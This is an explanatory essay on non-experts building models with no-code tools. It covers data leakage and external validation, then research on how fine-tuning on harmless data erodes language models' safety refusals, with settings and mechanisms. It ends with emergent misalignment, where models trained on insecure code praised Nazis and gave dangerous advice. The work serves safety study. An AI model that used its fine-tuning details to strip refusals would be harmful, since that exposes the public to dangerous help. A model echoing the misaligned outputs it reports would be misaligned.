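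Models that experts program also perform worse on data from new sites. *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes a skin-cancer model that recognised 45.2% of melanomas in data from Vienna, where its training images came from, and 18.6% in data from Barcelona. In *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* (2026), sensitivity fell from 99.1% to 87.8% at a hospital in Helsinki and to 80.7% at one in the Netherlands. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), the models' AUC fell by an average of 0.12 on outside data.

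Some models do only slightly worse on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) lists a prostate-cancer model whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 and a chest-scan model whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025), a systematic review found that most models did worse on outside data, but only about a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparable figure exists for no-code models alone, and the results above are too few and varied to show whether no-code models transfer worse than others.

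Experts often skip external validation too. Only 40 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) included it, and most of those just used another public dataset. In *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies that predicted diabetes and related outcomes. Most of the studies combined some automation with manual work, and few included external validation. Very high AUCs were more common in the studies with a higher risk of bias.

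### The case for clinicians as builders

The main argument for letting clinicians build models is that they understand the data and know what a model would be used for. The Leicester team had three people grade each papilledema image for severity and agree on a label. Singla and colleagues had two pathologists review the images they downloaded, and rejected five for poor quality. But this advantage shrinks when the data come from a public collection, because a doctor who can recognize a fracture still can't tell which patient an anonymous X-ray came from.

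No-code models have also matched or come close to hand-built ones on some tasks. Korot and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for a Google research team's model trained on about ten times as many images. It did less well at predicting whether people smoked, with an AUC of 0.64 against 0.71. In *Comparing Auto-Machine Learning and Expert-Designed Models in Diagnosing Vitreomacular Interface Disorders* (Durmaz Engin, Gokkan and colleagues, 2025), the AutoML model was excellent at recognising healthy retinas and full-thickness holes but missed more cases of two subtler conditions, according to Ferro Desideri and colleagues' summary. In *Detection of Myopia from Colour Fundus Photographs Using YOLO-Based Computer-Vision Models* (2026), clinicians found no statistically significant difference between their best no-code models and a consensus of clinicians, though this does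 not show that the two are equally good.

A model can be useful even if it is no better than a specialist. When Chen and colleagues averaged their model's tuberculosis estimates with those of five lung specialists, the AUC rose for four of the five. Wong and colleagues conclude that no-code tools let clinicians without easy access to AI experts build prototypes, which seems to be what most of these studies achieved.

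The Californian group disclosed its models' weaknesses at length, including patient overlap and the lack of external validation. The three papers therefore show that people who know about these problems may be unable to fix them, and that the platform will still train a model, report an excellent score and put the model online. The papers do not measure how often other builders overlook the same problems. The group followed published checklists for reporting medical AI, which prompt researchers to report where their data came from and how they tested the model, but someone who builds a model for a clinic and publishes nothing has no such prompt.

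A clinician's model could perform worse or better than the published ones. Researchers have more reason to write up a model with a high score, so published scores may overstate how well such models usually perform. But a clinic that trains a model on its own records can split the data by patient. If it uses the model only on its own patients, it will also face less distribution shift than a team that starts from a public dataset.

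## What beginners notice when the data are flawed

The Californian clinicians acknowledged in their papers that the same patients might appear in both their training and test images. Other builders might not notice such a fault. Detjen and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked 18 people to plan a stroke-prediction model from a table with several planted faults. Participants could use any help they liked, including ChatGPT. Their plans were weak, and a guidance tool improved them only a little. However, the paper does not report how many people spotted each fault.

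### The planted faults

Detjen and colleagues started from a public dataset on Kaggle. Each row describes one patient's age, blood glucose, smoking habits and so on, and the column to predict records whether the patient had a stroke. A script then made these changes:

- It added a column for survival three months after a stroke. Stroke patients have a 1 or a 0 there, and everyone else has a blank.
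- It deleted the body mass index (BMI) of 200 stroke patients, and filled in any missing BMIs of patients without a stroke with realistic values.
- It added exact copies of 100 rows.
- It added age bands beside the exact ages, and number codes beside the job categories. These columns are redundant but don't reveal the outcome.

The survival column is the most serious fault. It is filled in only for patients who had a stroke, so a model could get a perfect test score just by checking whether it is blank. But the hospital wants to warn people before they have a stroke, when the column is still blank for everyone, so a model that relied on it would rate every patient as low-risk. Replacing the blanks with the column's average wouldn't help, because the real values are all 0 or 1, and a value in between would still identify the patients who had no stroke.

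The BMI fault is harder to spot because BMI is reasonable to include in a medical model. After the changes, only stroke patients have a blank BMI. In the appendix excerpt, about 40 of the 50 stroke patients have no BMI. If the full table is similar, the rule "no BMI means a stroke" would find roughly 80% of the strokes with no false alarms. In a clinic, a blank may mean that nobody weighed the patient. Real records could have the same fault if, for example, staff didn't stop to weigh people who arrived with a stroke.

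A beginner who has learned to fill in missing values would probably do so here. But if every blank gets the same value, the model can learn to recognise that value instead. Under Detjen and colleagues' answer key, only people who remove the whole BMI column get the point.

The duplicate rows leak much less. If the software randomly puts 80% of the rows in the training set and the rest in the test set, it has a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, chance of separating a row from its copy. About 32 test rows would have an exact copy in the training set, and the model could predict those correctly by memorizing the copies. In a table of several thousand rows, this would raise the score only slightly.

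### What the 18 participants did

Most participants were students in technical subjects such as artificial intelligence or digital media, and the average age was 25. On average, they had about four years of programming experience and a year and a half of machine learning experience, and everyone needed basic knowledge of both to take part. They probably knew more than a typical user of a no-code tool.

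Each participant imagined being a data scientist in a hospital. The instructions said that missing a high-risk patient was worse than raising a false alarm. Participants chose steps from a list that included some unsuitable ones, and put their choices in order. The suitable steps included splitting the data and training the model. They then answered six questions about methods, including which faults the data had, what to do with each column, how to split the data and which metric to use.

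After about half an hour, they watched a video about mlguide, a tool that ranks methods for a given problem using rules drawn from the research literature. They then had about another half-hour to use the tool and correct their answers.

The average score for the plans rose from 5.67 to 7.78, a statistically significant increase. Each required step earned two points, and each missing step, unsuitable step or ordering mistake lost one. The appendix lists 11 required steps, so a perfect plan would have scored 22. Adding a missing step raises the score by three points, because it earns two and removes a one-point penalty, so the average improvement of 2.11 points amounts to less than one extra step per person. More experienced participants improved more.

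Everyone worked without mlguide first and with it second, so some or all of the improvement could have come from having more time and a second look at the problem.

The answers about specific methods, which cover most of what a builder needs to know to prevent leakage, did not improve significantly. But the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Detjen and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect a small effect, an average change of 0.3 standard deviations. For two scores from the same people, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting such a change gives a much larger number:

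n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 87

With 18 people, the average change would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to give the study the same chance.

Participants also rated their confidence in their solutions on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.72 before they used mlguide and 4.94 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Both are just above the midpoint of 4, so most people don't seem to have been very sure of their answers. The paper does not compare each person's confidence with their score, so it cannot show whether those who missed the faults were also the most confident.

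### Which faults they caught

The appendix contains the questions and the marking scheme, but no count of how many participants caught the survival column, the BMI problem or the duplicates. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because participants received a summary of each column and an excerpt that contained only stroke patients, instead of the full table.

The excerpt does not include both copies of any duplicated row. It shows many blank BMIs, but not that patients without a stroke have none. Participants could have found these faults only if the summaries showed them. The survival column is a fairer test because its name alone should make a careful reader wonder how anyone could know a patient's survival after a stroke that hasn't happened yet.

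Detjen and colleagues also asked which outside help people had used but did not report the answers, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether ChatGPT helped. The study provides no evidence about distribution shift either, because the script created no difference between the training data and the data the model would receive in use.

In a second experiment, the same people tried a visual no-code tool called AI Sandbox and a coding environment, Google Colab. They found the no-code tool more stimulating, rating it 1.28 on average against 0.16 for Colab on a scale from −3 to 3, but workload did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment did not measure whether people made fewer mistakes with one tool than with the other.

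### Studies of less technical users

Most of the 16 novices in Starkova and Howley's study had little or no coding experience. They may have failed to name the right metric partly because they lacked the vocabulary. One suggested "something like a difference of how close it is to an expected average", which is vague but does describe measuring an error.

The participants then built models with Starkova and Howley's tool, CoAutoML, which guides users by chat. Half had trained their first model within ten minutes of uploading the data. Afterwards, they rated their confidence that they could do such tasks on their own with the tool at a median of 6 out of 7.

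The models' accuracy varied much more than this suggests. Those that identified species of iris, a standard teaching exercise, were right every time, but those that predicted students' grades were right only 39% of the time on average. Another participant, despite being one of the three with more coding experience, mistakenly set up the grades task to predict an exam score instead of a letter grade. The high confidence ratings show that people can feel ready to work alone before they know how to judge the result, though the question was about using the tool, not about whether their models were accurate.

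CoAutoML asks users to enter examples with the answers they expect, and later shows the model's predictions beside those answers. One participant said the metrics "didn't really mean anything" but found this comparison much clearer. But most people entered only the required minimum of two examples, and a model with 70% accuracy would get both right about half the time.

Everyone in Thys and colleagues' study built a model, but experienced users reported more trust in the tool and a better understanding of it than novices did. This is some evidence against the common worry that novices trust automation blindly, but it does not show whether either group would have noticed a faulty column.

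In the largest of these studies, Qian Yang and colleagues interviewed and surveyed around 100 people who were already building models without formal training. According to Starkova and Howley's summary of the work, published in 2018, these builders often understood the subject of their data very well. But they relied too heavily on accuracy and tried to improve their models mainly by adding more data. None of those interviewed had tried feature engineering (changing or combining the input columns).

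Those habits would help little with the faults in the stroke table. The survival column would make accuracy look excellent, so the builder would have no reason to investigate. Adding more patients would not help, because the column would give away the answer for them too. The builder would need to remove the column, which someone who never changes the inputs is unlikely to do.

### Users who checked the results themselves

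Interviews with people who use AutoML at work are more reassuring. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, spoke to 16 users and found that many built a model by hand to compare with the automated one, or tested particular predictions in the field. One, a data scientist at a small healthcare company, had a model that identified objects in videos with a reported accuracy of 94%, but its accuracy was far lower in the team's own tests. The data scientist couldn't easily see how the tool had built the model, and eventually went back to building models by hand. It is unclear from the interview whether the cause was leakage, distribution shift or something else.

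These users had an average of five years' experience with machine learning. Xin and colleagues classed only two of them as novices, meaning they had no formal training in the field. One was the chief technology officer of a machine-learning software company and had eight years of experience. The other, a programme manager in a supply-chain business, recommended building a second model as a check, so people can be careful without formal training.

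Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users with between two and 16 years of experience and found that they knew the tools' limits well and had ways of working around them. The main limits they described were a lack of customisation, a lack of transparency and risks to privacy. Data leakage, of the kind that makes test scores misleading, was not among them.

Only some of the users' checks would detect a leak. A software engineer at a financial firm compared a new model's credit scores with those from an older, trusted model and treated a big difference as a warning. This would probably expose a leak unless the older model had the same one. A machine-learning engineer watched how performance on the training, validation and test data changed during training. This can reveal overfitting, but it would miss a leaking column present in all three sets, because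 performance would look good on all of them.

A researcher with little coding experience noticed that a speech service kept turning "7 to 9" into "729", so she asked her study participants to say "7 to 9 AM". She noticed the mistake because the output was obviously wrong. Data leakage is harder to notice because it makes the results look better than they should.

Sun and colleagues also report that people with less expertise relied more on the platform's features and were less likely to find workarounds. They don't give numbers, but this suggests that we can't assume beginners share the careful habits of experienced users. Both interview studies recruited people who already used AutoML, mostly in professional technical jobs.

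### Leakage in experts' work

One objection to focusing on beginners is that experts make the same mistakes. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) built a program that looks for common forms of leakage in data-science code. They ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, and found that leakage was pervasive. The people who write public notebooks presumably range from students to professionals, so the study shows that being able to program does not prevent leakage, but it does not show how often experts cause it.

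Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) surveys the problem across scientific fields. Detjen and colleagues cite it to argue that people who know the right procedure may still fail to follow it, for example by processing the data before separating the test set.

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 published studies and sorted them by risk of leakage. Low-risk studies stated clearly that they had kept each person's data on one side of the split. Moderate-risk studies were unclear about their methods. High-risk studies had split the data by image or brain region, had no held-out data, or had several other serious weaknesses.

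| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Mean accuracy | Studies with external validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

The studies with the weakest methods reported the best results. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differed in their data and tasks. The clearest evidence that leakage inflates accuracy comes from one study that split the same data in two ways. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when each person's data appeared in only the training set or only the test set.

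Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria: a low risk of leakage, external validation, and control for confounders such as age, sex and type of scanner, which a model can use to predict a diagnosis without detecting any sign of the disease. This figure is weak evidence of how common leakage was, because most studies failed the other two criteria. Only seven had external validation and eight controlled properly for confounders, whereas 27 had a low risk of leakage. The share with a probable leak would range from 14% if none of the moderate-risk studies leaked to 39% if all of them did.

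The review by Young and colleagues gives little evidence that the share of high-risk studies has fallen since 2020. They report a drop from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, which they see as a sign of growing awareness. But the earlier period contains only three studies, two of them high-risk, and the later figure appears to be two out of 21. At most two of the remaining studies, nearly all from 2020 and 2021, are high-risk.

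Expertise doesn't guarantee protection against leakage, as the objection says. Still, most of the Alzheimer's researchers split their data by person, which takes a deliberate decision. The studies of beginners don't report a similar figure, so we don't know how the two groups' error rates compare.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how often non-experts and experts miss the same faults, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Thys and colleagues compared novices with experienced users only on trust and understanding. Detjen and colleagues took experience into account, but all their participants were beginners or close to it. *LeakageDetector* (2025) describes a small user test of a tool that finds leakage in code and suggests fixes. Participants took an hour-long tutorial on leakage before the test, and answered a survey mainly about what the tool had found and how satisfied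 they were with it.

Whether non-expert builders notice flawed data better or worse than data scientists probably depends on the fault. A stroke doctor knows that hospitals record survival after a stroke, and might reject that column at once. A programmer with no medical knowledge might leave it in but remember to look for duplicate rows. The students in Detjen and colleagues' study mostly had technical rather than medical backgrounds, so their results can't settle the question.

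Detjen and colleagues have made the altered dataset and the script available to other researchers. A trial could give doctors, data scientists and complete novices the whole table and the same no-code tool, then count how many in each group removed the survival column, the BMI column and the duplicates before training. If 80% of data scientists and 50% of novices caught a particular fault, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference.

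## How training on harmless data weakens a model's refusals

A language model can lose refusals after training on data that contain no fault, so a builder can't find the cause by looking for one, as they could with a leaking column. In some experiments, models kept nearly all their refusals, while in others they went from answering a few percent of harmful requests to answering most of them.

### The first measurements

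Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that training on harmless data weakens a model's refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama, so careless training does not explain its result.

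Qi and colleagues then sent the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, such as malware and fraud. The harmful compliance rate is the share of such requests that a model answers instead of refusing. They had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only those rated 5.

| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
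| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates for the same model differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The team used the same prompt for each dataset before and after training, so the prompt does not account for the increases.

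Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8% and Llama's was 80.0%. People who train on harmful examples usually know what they are doing, but Qi and colleagues were also worried about builders who weaken a model's safety by accident. For example, someone might adapt a model into a chatbot for high-school students and assume its original safety training will survive.

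### Results on newer models

The largest recent drops in refusals appear in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca examples, comparing training that changes all the weights with LoRA, which uses less compute and learns a small correction to them. They also tested the model's knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Training | Harmful compliance rate | MMLU score |
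|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

AWS recommends a dataset of at least 100 examples for Canvas. Guo and colleagues trained the model on 100 Alpaca examples, going through them five times in batches of 20, and those 25 updates to the weights removed most of the refusals. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. One copy of the model refused every harmful test request after the extra safety training, then answered 85.7% of them after training on the same 100 examples.

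However, the runs that changed all the weights also damaged the model in other ways. An MMLU score of 28% is barely better than guessing among four options, so a builder might well notice the damage. The last row is more worrying in practice, because the model lost only about three points on MMLU while its harmful compliance rate rose sevenfold.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models on seven ordinary tasks, including school maths, medical exam questions and translation. Averaged over the tasks, the trained Llama 3 complied with 20% of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 with 19% and Mistral with 79%. Mistral's refusals were already weak before training. On one of the three sets of test requests, it complied with 65.5%, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5.

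Other teams found much smaller effects. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), Paramkusham trained three small models on medical, legal and financial data, similar to what a professional might upload to a no-code tool. For the two models with effective safety training, the rate at which they answered harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise, from 1.5% to 11.8%, was in Google's Gemma-2 2B after medical training. The third model, TinyLlama, answered all 200 harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so a builder who picked it from a menu would start with an unsafe model.

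In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the damage from ordinary harmless data "comparatively modest". They trained three Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 Alpaca examples and had another model rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On one standard set of requests, the trained models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13. In other runs, a model trained on 1,000 chat summaries answered 2% of the harmful requests, and one trained on 1,000 maths problems answered 3%.

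Those results are good evidence that a builder can fine-tune a model without losing its refusals, but they come from gentle training. Wang and colleagues used LoRA on only two of the several kinds of matrix in each layer, and their main runs went through the data little more than once. Guo and colleagues made five passes, and their LoRA runs seriously damaged Llama only with larger datasets. Their Qwen2.5 model was less affected, with a rate of 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

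### Why the measurements are unstable

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly and tested 150 saved versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended on details most people would consider trivial.

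One such detail is the random seed, a number that controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. With the same data and settings, a Llama model trained on Dolly answered 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A second detail is the temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses each word. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, where a model always picks the most likely word. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

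At a temperature of 0.7, the same model can also respond differently to the same request. When asked to insult Asian students, one of the trained Llama models responded with a scolding on one attempt and xenophobic abuse on another.

The same training can appear to make a model safer or less safe, depending on the test requests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. The trained model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

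They also found that automatic judges can label nonsensical responses as harmful. After they trained Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, the models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. Answering this way makes a model much less useful, but a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. One Qwen model's measured rate of unsafe responses rose from 27% to 49% after this training.

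Paramkusham found an even simpler error. The scoring program detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I can't", but it missed phrases with a curly apostrophe. Llama 3.2 1B therefore seemed to comply with 70% of harmful requests after training on legal data. The corrected program gave a figure of 10%. The first version of the paper had reported the 70% figure as a collapse in safety.

Both of these errors exaggerated the damage, but counting refusals can also hide some of it. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's web interface, the model refused harmful requests more often on average than before. Yet some of the answers it did give were abusive in a way the researchers had not seen from the original model.

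A difference of a few points in one run is therefore weak evidence. The apostrophe error and the stray letters cannot explain the increases Qi and colleagues found, because the study counted only the answers that GPT-4 rated most harmful. Training on harmless data does weaken refusals, but no single figure predicts by how much for a given builder's model.

### What the training objective leaves out

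Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the builder's answers become more probable. In Qi and colleagues' notation, θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change. Training looks for the Δθ that maximises

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the system prompt, and aᵢ is the answer the builder wants. The sum runs over only the builder's examples.

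If a shop uploads 500 questions about delivery with their answers, the training objective is a sum of 500 terms, none of which involves a request for help with fraud. Two versions of the trained model could give those answers exactly the same probabilities, even though one refuses 99% of harmful requests and the other refuses 10%. Both would get the same total, so the objective does not favour the safer one.

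This explains why nothing protects the refusals, but not why they weaken. They can weaken because the same weights produce both the delivery answers and the refusals. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. Write g_task for the gradient of the sum above, and g_ref for the gradient of log p(r | h), where r is a refusal and h a harmful request. In the simplest form of training, one small step changes the weights by η × g_task, where η is the learning rate. The refusal's log-probability then changes by approximately

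η × (g_ref · g_task)

The step that improves the delivery answers makes the refusal less likely if the dot product in brackets is negative, and more likely if it is positive. The positive case may be one reason fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. A larger learning rate makes the change larger in either direction.

Some researchers therefore blame weakened refusals on the examples whose gradients conflict most with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, as ranked by each of two published methods. The harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 6.2% to 53% with one method and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for random examples. Removing the worst examples would probably help a little, but the remaining data can still cause most of the increase in harmful compliance. This is consistent with the formula,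 which describes a single small training step and has to be recalculated after each one.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals regardless of what the model learns. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did far less damage. This fits the training objective, because the model already assigns high probability to its own answers and so has little to change. Builders can't easily use this finding to avoid the problem, because they usually fine-tune a model when its existing answers are not good enough.

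### Why refusals are so easy to disturb

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for the fragility of refusals. They overlap, and more than one may be right.

**The first few words.** A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

log p(a | u) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

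According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. It makes an opening such as "I'm sorry" very likely after a harmful request, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If the model begins with "Sure, here is" instead, safety training does much less to stop it from complying. Ordinary training examples nearly always begin with a helpful answer, so training on them could make helpful openings more likely for all requests, including harmful ones.

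*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this account with measurements at each position in an answer. A standard method of safety training made unsafe words less likely mainly near the start, and its effect had faded by positions 20 to 100. Introducing the training in stages had 2.7 times as much effect at those positions.

Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that refusals depend partly on an answer's opening words. They took models whose refusals had weakened and made each answer start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The harmful compliance rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, so the opening words were not the whole problem in the second model.

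**Similarity to the safety data.** *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that refusals weaken more when the builder's data resemble the examples used in safety training. Companies rarely publish those examples, so the researchers took a Llama-2 model without safety training and trained it themselves, using 5,000 safety examples that were either as similar as possible to the later fine-tuning data or as different as possible. All the models started with a harmful compliance rate of about 7%.

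After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% for the model with similar safety data and 39.7% for the one with dissimilar data. After fine-tuning on a set of chat summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. These differences are in the predicted direction but small compared with the overall rise from 7% to around 40%. The pattern did not hold in one test with only 1,000 safety examples, where a random selection did worse than both the similar and dissimilar ones. The ten-point difference that Hsiung and colleagues emphasise matches a run in which they had also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Similarity seems to affect how much a model's refusals weaken, but it probably isn't the main cause.

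**Disturbed routing.** Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but that detecting it no longer leads to a refusal. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the team measured how strongly the model's internal state favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger.

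They then copied the internal state of the safe model's last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This high figure is unsurprising, because a model computes its next word directly from the last layer's state. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the model's computation.

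The team also found that, in one part of the last layer, refusals had become 11 times more sensitive to small changes in the weights, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. However, this measure tends to rise whenever an answer becomes less likely, so the increase could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The speed at which refusals return may be the best evidence for the routing account. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests.

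**Learning to answer instead of refusing.** Safety training sometimes makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer harmless questions that they had tended to refuse, and the models then refused fewer harmful requests too. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of requests before this training and gave a recognisable refusal to only 6% afterwards. Its average harmfulness rating rose from 1.01 to 2.82 out of 5, so many of its answers were less than fully harmful. A content filter found nothing harmful in the training examples.

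The effect was weak when the model could learn a narrow exception for the training questions. Wang and colleagues tried to confirm the cause by training the model to refuse the same questions, but the model then refused most or all ordinary requests too, so the comparison was inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues' account suggests a risk for non-experts who fine-tune a model because it refuses legitimate questions, such as a pharmacist's questions about overdoses or a locksmith's about locks. They did not test a dataset like that, so how much it would weaken other refusals is unknown. Their account is less convincing for the collapse after 100 Alpaca examples, since a general collection of instructions contains few questions that a model would refuse. The first-words and routing accounts explain that case better.

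### Settings that matter, and who controls them

The learning rate has the clearest effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.0002, harmful compliance increased in all three models on most tasks. Qi and colleagues also saw more damage with a higher rate, and with smaller batches, where the model processed fewer examples before each update.

Zhang and colleagues use this result to dispute earlier work that concluded well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by training it for a specific task. They suggest that the earlier researchers used low learning rates and models with strong refusals. That seems plausible, but Paramkusham used the same high rate with LoRA and found only small increases, so a high learning rate does not always weaken refusals much.

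Findings conflict on whether more passes over the training data make a model more harmful. Qi and colleagues found that they did not necessarily do so, perhaps because an overtrained model gives worse answers of every kind. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that refusals usually weakened in the first pass or two and then recovered, although the smallest Llama model ended up more harmful on average. They do not know why the others recovered. A builder can't rely on either a short run or a long one to keep the model safe.

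The type of harmless data also affects how much refusals weaken. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 had a harmful compliance rate of 31% after training on maths word problems and 14% after training on translation. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work finding that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken refusals the most. A builder has little reason to suspect that a bulleted list of delivery options could have this effect. But the format alone does not determine the outcome, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on the same maths problems and saw little change in most of their models.

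A no-code tool may hide several of these choices. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could set only the number of passes. By June 2025, Fraser and colleagues could also set the batch size, up to 32, and the random seed in the web interface. OpenAI did not disclose the training method, so they could not tell whether the service changed all the weights or used something like LoRA. That difference mattered greatly in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A beginner using Unsloth Studio's presets would have no reason to change the learning rate without knowing what it does.

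Hiding a setting can sometimes make a model safer. If a platform fixes the learning rate at a low value, a beginner can't raise it to try to get better answers. A platform can also add its own protections, which may be why GPT-4o-mini became safer on average in Fraser and colleagues' tests. The risk is greater when software chooses among candidate models only by how well they fit the builder's examples, as Canvas does. It will select a candidate that fits the delivery questions slightly better even if that candidate has lost half its refusals.

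### Why the builder does not notice

The score that a builder watches usually goes up. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both accuracy and harmful compliance after LoRA training on school maths problems, and chose the most accurate version of each model, as a builder would:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
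| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Accuracy rose by at least 15 points in every case. Harmful compliance rose slightly in three models and fell sharply in the fourth, so a builder who saw only the accuracy could not have told whether refusals had become more or less common.

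Zhang and colleagues' results are less reassuring because the higher learning rate improved accuracy on most tasks but also increased harmful compliance. Somebody who tries both rates and keeps the better-scoring model will therefore often keep the less safe one. This is an ordinary and sensible way to choose a setting, and the task scores would not show the increase in harmful compliance.

Researchers ran all these experiments, and none observed non-expert builders fine-tuning a model. The claim that such builders overlook the weakened refusals is therefore an inference from what the tools display and what the training objective rewards. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are releasing a less safe model, but they did not survey any.

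A short test can mislead even a builder who compares the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. If a fine-tuned model answers 20% of harmful requests and the builder tries five unrelated ones, the chance of seeing only refusals is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 30 requests, the chance falls to 0.8³⁰, or roughly one in 800.

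## How faulty examples in one subject spread to others

Harmless training data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Faulty data can make it give harmful answers to ordinary questions on subjects the data never mentioned, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If someone trains a chatbot on a company's old support answers without checking every row, mistakes about one subject might make the chatbot behave badly on others. Researchers have produced this effect many times, but mostly with data in which every row was wrong.

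### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers in this training data contained security holes that the users had not asked for and were not told about. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

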